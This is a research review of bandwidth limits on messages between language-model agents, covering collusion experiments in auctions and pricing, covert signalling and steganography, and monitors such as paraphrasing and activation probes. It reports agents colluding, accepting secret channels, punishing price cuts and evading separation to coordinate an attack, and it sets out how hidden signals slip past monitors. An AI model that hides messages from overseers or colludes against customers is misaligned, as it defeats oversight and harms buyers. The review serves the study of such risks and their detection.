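Whether a longer message helps depends on what its reader already knows and how good the advice is. In *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of agents in which one has seen most of the task and advises the other on its next step. The receiver has to pick the right target, such as a file or a tool, and the right kind of action. The researchers cut messages written by a Qwen model to different lengths and showed them to three versions of GPT-5.4. The receiver lacks information in the coding tasks of ContextBench, but can often manage without advice in ToolSandbox, which tests the use of software tools.

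| Message budget (tokens) | Correct next steps, ContextBench | Correct next steps, ToolSandbox |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 56.7% | 88.3% |
| 8 | 63.3% | 66.7% |
| 16 | 70.0% | 58.3% |
| 32 | 70.0% | 40.0% |
| 64 | 68.3% | 26.7% |
| 128 | 70.0% | 25.0% |

On ContextBench, performance levels off at a budget of 16 tokens, about enough to write a file path and an action. On ToolSandbox, performance falls with every increase in the budget.

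The ToolSandbox column needs careful reading because it rests on 20 steps per receiver, and Xie and colleagues deliberately favored hard ones, including steps where the sender's message had already failed. Many of the messages were probably bad advice. In a separate test with GPT-5.4 as the sender, the same three receivers chose correctly on ToolSandbox 99% to 100% of the time with a message of up to 128 tokens, compared with 65% to 76% without one. This suggests that longer messages are not harmful in themselves, and that the four-token cap protected the receivers by cutting off most of a poor sender's advice.

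Limiting message length did little harm when the important words came early. On ContextBench, Xie and colleagues examined 480 messages written under a 128-token limit. The limit cut off 404 of them, but those all still included a target and an action. In a smaller run of 72 steps, doubling the limit raised accuracy only from 81.9% to 83.3%. Accuracy was measured by correct next steps, not finished repairs, so it could miss the value of an explanation that helps later.

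The form of a message mattered as much as its length. On one set of ToolSandbox steps, receivers chose correctly 75.0% of the time when the advice came as labelled fields and 55.6% when it came as prose. Xie and colleagues also replaced the plain names in some messages with indirect labels that kept the meaning. Accuracy fell by 13.5 points on a customer-service benchmark, by 6.0 on ContextBench and by 3.5 on ToolSandbox, and stayed the same on a test of function calls. Rewording messages to disrupt hidden signals can therefore make them harder for a model to use even if their meaning is preserved, although an ordinary paraphrase would be milder than these labels.

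Agents can save bandwidth by sending fewer messages rather than shorter ones. Xie and colleagues built a selector that estimates whether a message is worth sending. On 300 ContextBench steps, accuracy was 65.0% with no messages, 78.7% with a message every time and 73.7% with the selector, which used 46% fewer tokens than messaging every time. On 36 ToolSandbox steps, accuracy was 100% with the selector and 80.6% with a message every time. Limiting how often agents send messages can thus save a lot of bandwidth with little loss of accuracy if the messages to drop are chosen well.

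### Fewer links when most agents are unreliable

Choosing the right links between agents matters just as much. In *TodyComm*, Fan, Tognoli and colleagues (2026) had six GPT-4.1-nano agents answer test questions together over four rounds. In the hardest condition, four of the six turned against the group in the third or fourth round and argued for a wrong answer. The researchers trained a selector on whether the group's answers were right, and it decided before each round who would hear from whom. The researchers then limited each agent to one incoming and one outgoing link.

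| Test | Accuracy with no cap on links | Accuracy with one link each way |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 64.7% | 70.6% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 81.1% | 83.3% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 80.5% | 83.5% |
| MedQA (medicine) | 57.5% | 56.5% |

The cap usually improved accuracy when four agents, a majority, were unreliable. With only two unreliable agents, most of the group was reliable, and the cap changed accuracy by less than a point on every test.

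Most of the gain came from the selector. On MMLU, with four unreliable agents and no selector, groups in which every agent heard from every other scored 41.4% and groups with random links scored 42.1%, so cutting links at random barely helped. But the selector needs training questions with known answers, and a team working on a new problem may have none. Fan and colleagues didn't examine whether the agents that remained linked could use their links for something other than the task.

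Cutting message length could have a much more abrupt effect in a team with many layers. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) analyses teams in which each manager takes a majority vote of the reports from below and passes the result up. Shorter messages are more likely to arrive with the wrong meaning. Suppose agents at the bottom are right 55% of the time on a yes-or-no question, their errors are independent, and each manager hears from three of them.

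- If 10% of the reports arrive reversed, the manager is right 56.0% of the time. The small advantage grows with each layer.
- If 20% arrive reversed, the manager is right 54.5% of the time, and each further layer brings the team closer to a coin toss.

The threshold is a message error rate of one in six, and the rate must be lower still when agents tend to make the same mistakes, as copies of one model do. A manager with a limited context can also take reports from fewer agents when the reports are longer. Liu and colleagues tested the theory only with simulated agents, so no one yet knows how many tokens a real team would need to stay below the threshold. But a cap on message length that seems harmless in a test with one manager might ruin a team with five layers of managers.

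### The room left for other messages

In nearly all of these tasks, the messages could carry far more information than the work required. The table compares the two amounts, assuming a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one token per word in the Stag Hunt, and a coding task with 1,000 files and four kinds of action.

| What the agent has to convey | Bits needed | Message allowed | Most bits it could carry |
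|---|---|---|---|
| A choice in the Stag Hunt | 1 | One word | 17 |
| Bob's value in the three-bit example | 1 | One recommendation | 1 |
| One of four moves in a maze | 2 | Four probabilities in whole percentages | 17 |
| A file and an action in ContextBench | 12 | 16 tokens | 266 |
| A legal fact in TeamGym | Unknown | 128 tokens | 2,126 |

Ordinary writing carries far less information than these maximums, but even at one bit per token, 128 tokens are more than enough for a cartel's sales report or a signal about a bid. The caps at which performance levelled off, 16 tokens in one experiment and 128 in another, would therefore prevent a long negotiation but not a short signal.

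Even a one-word message can hide two bits if a monitor would accept "stag", "together", "cooperate" or "hunt" as normal. A choice between two buttons would serve the same purpose with one bit. Probabilities are convenient for hiding information because no monitor could object to 61% in place of 62%. Rounding each probability to the nearest ten percentage points would cut the maximum they could hide from 17 bits to about 8. The labelled fields in ToolSandbox are encouraging because they improved the work and probably leave an agent less freedom in its wording than prose does.

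It is uncertain how far these results would carry over to working systems. The experiments tested between one and eight models each, many of them small or old, and whether messages helped at all often differed between models. Most tasks took a single step or a few rounds. An engineering project lasting days might need explanations that a legal question doesn't, and it would give agents more time to learn each other's habits.

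None of the experiments measured collusion, so they provide no data on *D*(*B*), the curve for harm. No agent could profit by coordinating against a customer or an overseer, and the score rose whenever the group did better, so a cartel would also have scored well. If "stag" had meant a high price and "hare" a low one, the same single word would have raised the rate of price fixing from 0% to 96.7%.

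## Experiments on communication and collusion between language-model agents

An experiment on collusion needs someone who loses when the agents coordinate, which in a market is the buyer. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) had five sellers and five buyers trade an unnamed metal for 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer, so the competitive price was $90, halfway between the two. In each round, each agent could name one price and trade at most one lot. If a bid met or exceeded an ask, the trade went through at their average.

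All the agents ran on GPT-4.1 and had instructions to make as much profit as possible. Each seller could send the other sellers a message every round in ten sessions, but could not send messages in another ten. The instructions did not suggest using the messages to fix prices.

### Higher asking prices and fewer trades

The mean trade price was $90.52 with messages (95% confidence interval $88.06 to $92.87) and $87.71 without (95% confidence interval $86.18 to $89.69). If the two sets of sessions are independent, the interval for the $2.81 difference is roughly −$0.20 to $5.80. This barely includes zero, so the difference could be due to chance.

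The sellers' behavior gives clearer evidence. When sellers could message each other, their asking prices stayed above $90 on average and moved closer together over time. Without messages, asking prices did not stay above the competitive level after the first ten rounds. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, read each seller's private reasoning (but not its messages) and scored it from 1 to 4 for signs of coordination. Scores were significantly higher when sellers could communicate. The model gave nearly the same scores when it repeated the task, which shows that its scoring was consistent but not that it recognized collusion correctly.

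The sellers made less money when they could talk. Dividing their total profit by the profit on an average lot gives a rough estimate of how many lots they sold, out of a possible 150:

| Condition | Mean trade price | Sellers' total profit | Estimated lots sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 | 79 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 | 43 |
| Messages with oversight | $86.24 | $365 | 58 |
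| Messages with pressure for profit | $96.26 | $378 | 23 |
| Messages with both | $96.16 | $450 | 28 |

By this estimate, when the sellers could talk, buyers were about $570 worse off per session and sellers about $160 worse off. About four fifths of the buyers' loss came from trades that never happened. These figures are uncertain, because the interval for profit without messages runs from $385 to $919, but they suggest that price alone can greatly understate the harm. Agrawal and colleagues also found that sellers who could talk got more profit from their high asking prices toward the end, so they might have done better in a longer market.

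The choice of model affected prices about as much as the messages did. In separate sessions, all with messages, the mean price was $91.44 for sellers running on GPT-4.1 and $88.63 for those running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The intervals for these two means also overlap.

### A limit of five characters

The sessions with oversight come closest to a direct test of a bandwidth limit on colluding agents. A notice told the sellers that the exchange was monitoring their messages and would revoke the license of anyone caught colluding. An overseer, also a language model, scored the messages from 1 to 4 each round. The first score of 4 brought another warning and a permanent limit of five Unicode characters per message for every seller. (Unicode is the standard set of characters for computers, and covers most of the world's scripts as well as symbols and emojis.)

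The mean price fell to $86.24, asking prices spread further apart, and coordination scores dropped. Some sellers still tried to coordinate with a single arrow or an emoji, and one wrote "wait".

We can't tell how much of this was due to the limit, because the sellers also had the warnings and the overseer, and no session used the limit alone. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that lower bandwidth made it harder to agree on prices, but only as one plausible explanation. The threat of punishment may also have mattered, since removing messages altogether lowered the mean price by $2.81, while oversight lowered it by $4.28 even though the sellers could still send something. The difference is small enough to be chance, but if it is real, lost bandwidth can't explain all of the drop under oversight.

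A five-character limit also allows more information than it might seem to. Unicode has about 155,000 characters, so each one can carry up to log₂ 155,000 ≈ 17.2 bits, and five can carry about 86. Naming a price between $80 and $100 to the nearest cent takes only 11 bits, and "96.50" fits within the limit. Sellers could therefore still name a price, though the limit could stop them from arguing for it or reassuring each other.

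Pressure for profit outweighed the oversight. In some sessions, the company's chief executive sent each seller a message saying that management was tracking its average sale price and would decommission it if its margins were too low. The mean price was $96.16 with both this message and the oversight, almost the same as the $96.26 with the message alone. Collusion may not fully explain these prices, since a seller judged by its average price has its own reason to hold out for more, as Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge. Limiting communication between sellers would not remove that reason.

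### Adding a private channel to a team

Agents can also collude within a team that is supposed to share one goal. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave teams of agents jobs such as dividing up software tasks. For 19 models, they compared runs with and without a private channel between two randomly chosen members. The agents' instructions were otherwise the same and did not hint at collusion.

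Nakamura and colleagues measured both what the pair said and what it did. A language model scored the conversations from 0 to 5 for collusion. To assess actions, the researchers calculated each agent's regret, which is how much more reward it could have earned by choosing differently if everyone else's choices had stayed the same. The pair's advantage is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of the pair.

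The private channel raised the conversation score by 0.51 on average, with an interval of 0.35 to 0.71. The pair's advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so there may have been no gain. Eleven of the 19 models showed some increase in advantage, little more than the half expected by chance. The researchers then picked GPT-4.1-mini because its effect looked large, ran it 50 times, and found a significant gain of 2.18, which they treat as exploratory.

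Even the increase in collusive talk calls for some caution. One of the three scoring guides lists secrecy as a sign of strong collusion, so a conversation may score higher simply because it is private. In one example from a pair with no instruction to collude, an agent claims a task that suits it and suggests that the two avoid duplicating work, which is what the team's designer would want.

Agents told to favor their pair colluded more openly. The conversation score rose by at least one point in 15 of the 19 models, and the pair gained an advantage in 15. But agents often agreed on a plan in text and then acted differently, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". Two agents running on Kimi-K2 gained little even when they were allowed to choose before everyone else, and they didn't take better actions that were available.

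The harm agents can do through a private channel can also depend heavily on what they control. In a simulated hospital, colluding pairs usually achieved their aims if one agent managed the shared supplies, while pairs from ordinary departments often failed.

Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of extra capacity. The private channel hid the pair's messages from the others, but it also gave the pair more capacity to communicate. A control group with the same extra capacity in public would help separate the two effects. If capacity matters more, a bandwidth limit should help, whereas if secrecy matters more, a designer could open the channel to inspection without reducing its bandwidth. Auditing the private channel significantly reduced collusion in their tests, which is some evidence for inspection.

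Limiting the links between agents could take away honest agents' means of checking false claims, as well as the colluders' channel. In a meeting-scheduling task, Nakamura and colleagues had several dishonest agents each spread a false claim about a different coworker, such as that the coworker was away all week. Belief in the claims often stayed low when every agent was linked to all the others or to one central agent, because honest agents could check a claim with others nearby.

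### Agents that choose a secret channel

Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *VOLUNTARY COLLUSION WITH SECRET TOOLS IN COMPETING LLM AGENTS*, let agents decide whether to accept a private channel, a choice the teams in COLOSSEUM did not have. The agents played two four-player games. In Liar's Bar, players lay cards face down and claim what they are, and the next player may challenge the claim. In Cleanup, players gather apples, which stop growing unless somebody cleans the river.

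One player could accept or refuse a tool described in the offer as secret and unfair to the others. If the player accepted, it invited a partner, who could also refuse. The tool was either a private message channel or a strategic hint that both partners would receive.

Ten of the 12 models accepted the channel every time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B refused every offer. When the offer described the same private channel in neutral words, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it 100% of the time and Qwen2.5-72B 58%. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, were also sensitive to the wording. A model that refuses an unfair advantage may therefore still accept the same advantage when the offer doesn't describe it as unfair.

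An agent can prevent an alliance by refusing to join it. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of the channel, but it usually chose Claude as its partner and Claude refused, so only 30% of its proposed alliances formed. This protection would disappear if every agent ran on a model that accepts such offers.

Zeng and Rudzicz then let four small models use the tools during play. In Liar's Bar, players with the private channel challenged 30.7% of the time, down from 97.6%, and scored 31.8 points per game instead of 10.3. About 80% of their messages revealed the sender's cards, and 74% contained a promise not to challenge the partner.

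A tight bandwidth limit would interfere with partners telling each other their cards, since that takes new bits every hand, but not with a promise they need to make only once.

The hint gives an idea of how much harm partners can do without a private channel. It gave both partners the same advice, which in Liar's Bar was to leave each other unchallenged and go after the other players. Zeng and Rudzicz measured how evenly the four players' scores were spread, with 1 meaning that all scores were equal:

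| Game | No tool | Shared hint | Private channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Bar | 0.741 | 0.694 | 0.595 |
| Cleanup | 0.937 | 0.786 | 0.670 |

The hint caused about a third as much inequality as the channel in Liar's Bar, and more than half as much in Cleanup, where it also arrived five games later. It worked much like Aumann's mediator, by coordinating the partners from outside. Closing a private channel would leave this part of the harm in place if agents could get a common plan elsewhere, such as from a shared prompt. The proportions are rough because the experiments used only three repetitions and models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

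### Thirty words and no cartel

Agents that can communicate cannot always work out how to collude. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026), two traders privately learn what an asset is worth and decide how much to buy or sell. Large orders move the price against both traders, so if they colluded, both would trade less. Each trader can send the other one message of at most 30 words per period.

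Among messages between traders running on Qwen3-8B, excluding those that gave the asset's value as zero, 79% to 84% proposed acting jointly. But more than half proposed trading more, which is the opposite of what a cartel needs, and only 10% to 24% proposed trading less. On a scale where 0 is the competitive outcome and 1 is a perfect cartel, the pairs scored −6.5 when they could see each other's orders and −4.8 when they couldn't, meaning they traded far more aggressively than ordinary competitors would.

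Tran and Yu also tested whether either trader would punish the other for cheating. They copied the running market, forced one trader in the copy to deviate for a single period, and compared its rival's next moves in the copy and the original. Qwen3-8B traders did not respond to the deviation, and none of their messages contained a threat. Thirty words were more than enough to agree on smaller orders, so the traders were limited by the lack of a workable plan rather than by bandwidth, and more capable models might have found such a plan.

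Messages between sellers may even coincide with less harm. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) simulated an online shop with fixed prices, where sellers could pass off poor products as good ones. With only a rating system in place, sellers made 45.8 such sales per run without messages and between 7.4 and 9.8 with them. The runs with messages also told sellers about financial pressures such as rising fees, so the drop can't be attributed to the messages.

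### High prices with no message channel

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, first released in 2024) showed that pricing agents can do harm without exchanging messages. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes that experiment and repeats it with another model.

Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products over 300 periods. Each agent saw both firms' past prices but only its own sales and profit, and kept its own notes from one period to the next. The agents could influence each other only through their prices. The researchers told them to maximise long-run profit, using one of two versions of the instructions. In the cautious version, they told the agents to avoid anything that would undermine profitability. In the bolder version, they encouraged risky experiments and noted that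 undercutting a competitor usually leads to more sales.

After 21 runs with each version, prices were above the competitive level with both. With the cautious version, prices were substantially higher and profits came close to those of a monopoly. Neither version told the agents to collude or cooperate. To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues rewound some runs and replaced an agent's notes with text that expressed concern about a price war. The agent then set higher prices than it had originally.

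Prices themselves carry information. A price between $1 and $2, set to the nearest cent, can convey up to 6.7 bits, or about 2,000 bits over 300 periods. Limiting messages doesn't remove this channel, because the market can't work unless sellers name prices. In the double auction, an asking price between $80 and $100 could also convey up to 11 bits per round, so sellers had a channel even in sessions without messages. Agrawal and colleagues note that a seller could lower its price by one cent during a lull to signal cooperation.

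Because Fish and colleagues' agents could see every price, they also had no need for sales reports like those in Awaya and Krishna's cartel.

### Remedies that leave communication alone

Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and got a weaker version of the same result. With the cautious instructions, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. With the bolder instructions, the average price was slightly below the competitive level.

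Garra then tried three remedies, with seven runs for each remedy and each version of the instructions. One was a warning that the market was monitored. Another was a penalty that grew with the size and duration of the overcharge, which the agents experienced only as lower profit. The third was a new competitor that set random prices around the old competitive level. The results for the cautious instructions were:

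| Remedy | Average price | Competitive price | Monopoly price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.47 | 1.93 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 1.47 | 1.93 |
| Penalty | 1.51 | 1.47 | 1.93 |
| New competitor | 1.33 | 1.38 | — |

The warning removed a little over half of the overcharge, and the penalty removed about 86%. The new competitor pushed prices below the competitive level for the new market, although part of that drop comes from having another seller. Seven runs are too few for precise estimates, but all three remedies lowered prices, and none changed how much the agents could communicate.

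The right remedy for high prices depends on their cause. Two sellers may be deterring each other from cutting prices, or they may have misjudged the market or be following a rule of thumb. Tran and Yu found signs of such rules in six of seven tests with open-weight models. When they multiplied all the money amounts by ten, which shouldn't affect a rational seller, the agents' prices moved relative to the competitive level.

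Models that charge identical prices can respond differently to a price cut. Tran and Yu trained small models against different rivals and then paired each model with a copy of itself. Models trained against a rival that copied their last price learned to charge about twice their costs, and so did many trained against a rival that kept undercutting them. But the models trained against the copying rival did not respond to a 10% price cut, so making the cut would have been profitable. Four of the nine training runs against the undercutting rival produced models that responded to the cut and made it unprofitable.

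More capable models may be better at enforcing high prices. Tran and Yu ran Fish and colleagues' experiment with GPT-5.2 and the cautious instructions, and prices settled near the cartel level in two of eight sessions. In both, when the researchers forced one seller to cut its price by 10%, the other seller matched the cut in full. They then reran one of these sessions with the same notes but told the agents that only current profit counted. This time the other seller matched only about 40% of the cut, roughly what an ordinary competitor would do. GPT-5.2 was therefore punishing price cuts to protect future profit, using only its own prices.

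### The missing curve for harm

A brief search found no experiment that varies message size in steps and measures collusion at each step. The double auction experiment has sessions with no messages, with ordinary messages and with messages limited to five characters, but the limit was combined with threats, so its effect can't be isolated. The experiment also can't show how much useful coordination a limit would prevent, because the sellers' messages had no legitimate purpose.

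A better test would give the same agents a shared job and a chance to profit at somebody else's expense. The tasks in COLOSSEUM already do this, since they record the whole team's score as well as the pair's advantage. Researchers could keep the instructions and oversight fixed and vary the message limit, starting with no messages and then allowing one bit, a few characters, a sentence and free text. They would also need to measure what the agents can signal through their actions, because agents under a tighter limit might just signal that way instead.

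Such a test would need many more sessions than these studies used. If prices vary between sessions as much as they did in the double auction, researchers would need about 23 sessions per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $2.81. Prices under two neighboring limits might differ by only $1, and detecting that difference would take about 180 sessions per condition.

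## Measuring and detecting hidden signals between language models

In theory, a 100-token message can hide 100 bits if each token has an entropy of one bit, but language models may hide far less. Researchers measure the actual amount by giving one model a secret, letting it write to a second model, and counting how often the second model identifies the secret.

A success rate has to be compared with chance, because a receiver who guesses among four equally likely secrets is right 25% of the time. If the receiver is right with probability *p*, each message carries at least

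2 − *H*(*p*) − (1 − *p*) log₂ 3

bits, where *H*(*p*) is the entropy of being right or wrong. This is zero at 25% and two bits at 100%.

The receiver might also have learned the secret some other way, so a good experiment includes a control that replaces the message. In *Despite Instructions*, Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that some 2026 models developed private meanings for approved messages through repeated feedback. Each message could carry at most two bits. Pairs of GPT-5.6 Sol agents identified the secret 98.8% of the time, which meant each message carried at least 1.9 bits. When the researchers replaced every message with the same standard one, the rate fell to 27.5%. When they substituted a message written for a different secret, the receiver chose that other secret in all 160 trials, so the information must have been in the messages.

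A receiver with no memory of earlier exchanges scored only 26.2% on the original messages. A monitor that reads each message separately has a similar disadvantage.

### What models do when asked and when not asked

Early tests mostly asked models to hide information. In 2024, Motwani and colleagues found that models had a limited but quickly growing ability to do this, with a marked improvement in GPT-4. They also found that hiding improved faster than detection by equally capable overseers. Shportko's experiment with three hidden bits per sentence also measured what models can do when asked.

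Other models have hidden information without being asked to. Mathew, Matthews and colleagues showed in *Hidden in Plain Text* that simple hidden signals can emerge when training rewards the wrong thing. In Dineen and colleagues' experiment, the sender was told to keep the secret, but the pair scored only when the receiver acted on it correctly. With Sol as the receiver in every game, GPT-5.6 Terra did almost as well as Sol did as the sender, Claude Opus 5 got the information across in three games out of ten, and GPT-5.6 Luna stayed near chance.

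There is much less evidence of models hiding signals when they are neither asked nor rewarded for it. In a related case outside the laboratory, agents used a new channel instead of hiding a signal in an approved one. According to Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?*, around 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to keep apart contacted each other in July 2026, and about 700 of them went on to coordinate an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The intended bandwidth between these agents was zero, so the failure was in enforcing the limit.

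### What rewording achieves

Rewording text reduces how much models can hide in it. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites an experiment by Roger and Greenblatt in which rewording limited the schemes they built to about three bits per kilobyte of text. But the same paper reports that when Mathew and colleagues optimised one-bit signals to survive rewording, the receiver still read them correctly more than 90% of the time on a set of algebra problems. At 90% accuracy, each signal carries about half a bit. Rewording can therefore block a long hidden message but still let through a yes-or-no answer about a bid that is usually read correctly.

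The timing also matters. Dineen and colleagues had a separate model reword messages either after the agents had learned to communicate or from the first exchange:

| When rewording began | Secrets identified | Bits per message, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 98.8% | 1.9 |
| After the agents had learned | 45% | 0.14 |
| From the first exchange | 75% to 87.5% | 0.8 to 1.3 |

The agents in the late-rewording test had no chance to adjust, which may be why late rewording looks more effective. Agents that faced rewording from the start had 60 rounds to adapt. There were only three such games, but they suggest that testing rewording on an established signal can overstate the protection it gives.

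Rewording also damaged honest content. The researchers judged that only 28 of 160 reworded messages preserved the facts of an accurate original. In one case, the original said logs were available, but the reworded version said they were under active review.

Motwani and colleagues point out that rewording can't remove a signal carried by the choice of what to say. Zhou and May (2026), in *Conceptual Steganography*, found that signals carried by patterns of reasoning survived rewording better than signals carried by keywords, although a rewording model that knew the strategy closed much of the channel. Anwar and colleagues also narrowed the steganographic gap by training a model to reword messages. They note that rewording can narrow the gap by making a message less useful to the receiver or by making it clearer to the sentinel.

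Further training can remove a hidden signal that someone has trained into a model. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) describes models whose hidden bits could initially be recovered from their output with 96% accuracy. After harmless further training on about 1,500 examples, accuracy fell to 65%, and after 7,000 it was 50%, no better than guessing. The first drop alone cuts the information each hidden bit can carry from about 0.76 bits to 0.07. Further training wouldn't necessarily help against signals that agents develop while working together, as Dineen and colleagues' agents did without any change to their parameters.

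### Looking inside the models

A monitor with access to the models themselves can examine their activations instead of relying on the text. Activations are the large sets of numbers a model computes as it processes text. A probe is a simple classifier trained to recognise a pattern in these numbers, such as one that distinguishes colluding agents from honest ones.

Researchers at Oxford's Witt Lab and elsewhere tested such probes on a benchmark called NARCBench. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, trained the probes on committee discussions in which two of four members had secret instructions to push for a particular decision. They combined the scores of all the agents in a group, then applied the detectors without retraining to two other sets of tasks:

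- A set of 72 runs covered six kinds of work, including code review and stock analysis. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best method on Llama 3.1 70B caught 38% of colluding runs.
- In 40 blackjack runs, half of them honest, one player counted cards and signalled to a partner through table talk. On the same model, the best method caught every colluding run with no false alarms.

The blackjack result is impressive because a monitor reading the text, Claude Sonnet 5, flagged every run as collusion when told to look for suspicious behavior, according to Oxford Engineering. But 20 honest runs are too few to establish a 1% false-alarm rate. A detector that wrongly flagged 14% of honest runs would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 20. The best way to combine the scores also varied between models, and anyone running a real monitor would have to choose one in advance.

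The probes may also have been detecting the instructions to collude rather than a decision to do so. All the colluders in the training data had these instructions, and none of the honest agents did. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) added agents that received the instructions but refused. A probe trained using the NARCBench method could not distinguish these agents from colluders.

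Their main test set had 1,000 attempts at collusion and 1,900 honest runs, all involving committees. The table shows how many attempts each detector caught before the vote, at a false-alarm rate of 1%:

| Detector | What it needs | Attempts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier using each member's stated position | Public messages | 5% |
| Best language-model judge | Public messages | 25% |
| Probe trained on NARCBench | Every agent's activations | 7% |
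| Probe trained with refusers among the honest agents | Every agent's activations | 86% |
| Probe trained on agents free to join or refuse | Every agent's activations | 45% |

The probe with the 86% result also mostly detected the instructions. When Mohsin and Rahman removed the instructions from the agents' context, it could barely separate colluders from refusers. It could still help a company find out that someone had slipped an instruction to its agents. The 45% result is a better guide to detecting the decision to collude. If one run in 1,000 involved collusion, the probe with that result would raise about 22 false alarms for every real case it caught.

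In 57% of the attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote. The language-model judge caught 25%, more than the 5% in the first row that Mohsin and Rahman treat as a ceiling for monitors that read the text. The wording must therefore contain some evidence beyond the positions that members take.

Probes trained on agents told to collude may miss collusion that agents start on their own. Rose and colleagues tested their probes on pairs of agents that had to approve or reject each other's work. They counted collusion by at least one agent in 229 of 480 rounds, and three of their five detection methods did no better than chance. However, a fault in the message limit kept the agents from sending enough for a proper check, and the researchers acknowledge that some approvals may have been poor judgement instead of collusion. A tight message limit can deprive even an honest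 agent of the information it needs to check a partner's work.

### Comparing agents across runs and owners

When agents belong to different companies, there may be no one who can access all of their activations. Denamganaï's test instead requires the agents' logged prompts and a way to rerun them. It rewords a message and measures how much the receiver's choices change, on a scale from 0 to 1. It then repeats this with an outsider, a fresh copy of the same model without the receiver's private instructions and notes. If the receiver relies on a signal hidden in the wording, its choices should change and the outsider's should not.

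The test used 50 simulated markets, in which some pairs of sellers were told to use a code. With the code alone, the partner reacted more strongly than the outsider, by 0.59 (95% interval 0.41 to 0.75). In the three kinds of market without a code, the difference was between −0.10 and −0.01. A language model that read all the sellers' messages flagged nine of ten markets with no collusion, but only six of ten with the code.

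These results pool ten markets of each kind, so they don't give a detection or false-alarm rate for a single market. Denamganaï also used a code that rewording would destroy, and the test can't detect signals carried by the choice of what to say. The test does show which agent acts on the signal.

A monitor that spans several companies may not have the prompts either. Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, proposes a detector that uses only messages, tool calls and their timing, possibly from just some of the agents. It looks for relationships that recur across many runs, such as a link between how one supplier words its bids and which supplier wins. To test a link, it shuffles the agents' identities and checks how often an equally strong link appears by chance. Ghanem sets the false-alarm rate at 1% or 0.1%, using runs known to be honest.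 The planned tests involve agents with tools and memory, but the paper has only placeholder results, so the detection rate is unknown.

Other work provides some support for pooling records. Mohsin and Rahman cite an experiment by Makins and colleagues in which attacks split among several copies of a model got past monitors that checked one copy at a time, unless the defender knew which copies belonged together.

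### How close do the signals come to the ceiling?

A kilobyte of English is roughly 250 tokens, so at one bit per token it could hide up to 250 bits. Shportko estimated about 39 bits before rewording and 14 after, or 16% and 6% of that maximum. Roger and Greenblatt's three bits are about 1%.

The agents came much closer to the ceiling when it was low. In one version of Dineen and colleagues' experiment, the sender could use only four fixed sentences, which allow at most two bits. Sol pairs still identified the secret 95% of the time, so they conveyed at least 1.6 bits. Halving the length of free text may therefore remove capacity that the agents weren't using and leave a two-bit signal intact. The ceiling is also a more realistic guide to what agents can send when they can run code. Rose and colleagues cite work by Rippin and colleagues showing that models with coding tools can hide messages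 securely.

Less traffic also leaves a detector less evidence, as the square-root law implies. Suppose each message hides two bits and shifts a detector's score by half a standard deviation, with independent errors. If the detector averages the scores and allows 1% false alarms, its chance of catching the agents is:

| Messages | Hidden bits sent | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 128 | 95% |
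| 16 | 32 | 37% |
| 4 | 8 | 9% |
| 1 | 2 | 3% |

Cutting traffic from 64 messages to four removes 94% of the hidden bits but makes the agents about ten times less likely to be caught. That is worthwhile if the danger is that agents leak a database, which takes many bits, but not if they could signal a bid, which takes only a few.

Shorter messages should affect probes less, because a probe takes one reading per message regardless of length, though fewer messages still mean fewer readings. A designer can also lower hidden capacity by restricting the choices within each message without reducing the number of messages, which keeps the monitor's sample large. Clearing the agents' memory between tasks could also help, since Dineen and colleagues' receivers performed near chance without their history, but honest agents would lose what they had learned about working together.

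## Auctions, airlines and laboratory games where people's messages were restricted

Regulators have tried restricting what competitors can tell each other, and economists have studied auction bids and airfares to see what changed. The competitors were people, but they had far more at stake than the AI agents in any experiment so far, and some dealt with each other for years.

### Nine bits at the end of a bid

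The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has auctioned radio spectrum licenses since 1994. It offers many licenses at once, and bidding continues in rounds until nobody raises any bid. In the early auctions, bidders could bid any whole-dollar amount above the minimum, and everyone could see who had bid what. *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 1999) studied an auction that ran from August 1996 to January 1997, in which 153 bidders competed for 1,479 licenses in 493 local markets.

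Each market had a number of up to three digits. Bids were often hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, so a bidder could name a market in the last three digits of a bid for less than $1,000. Naming one market out of 493 takes about nine bits.

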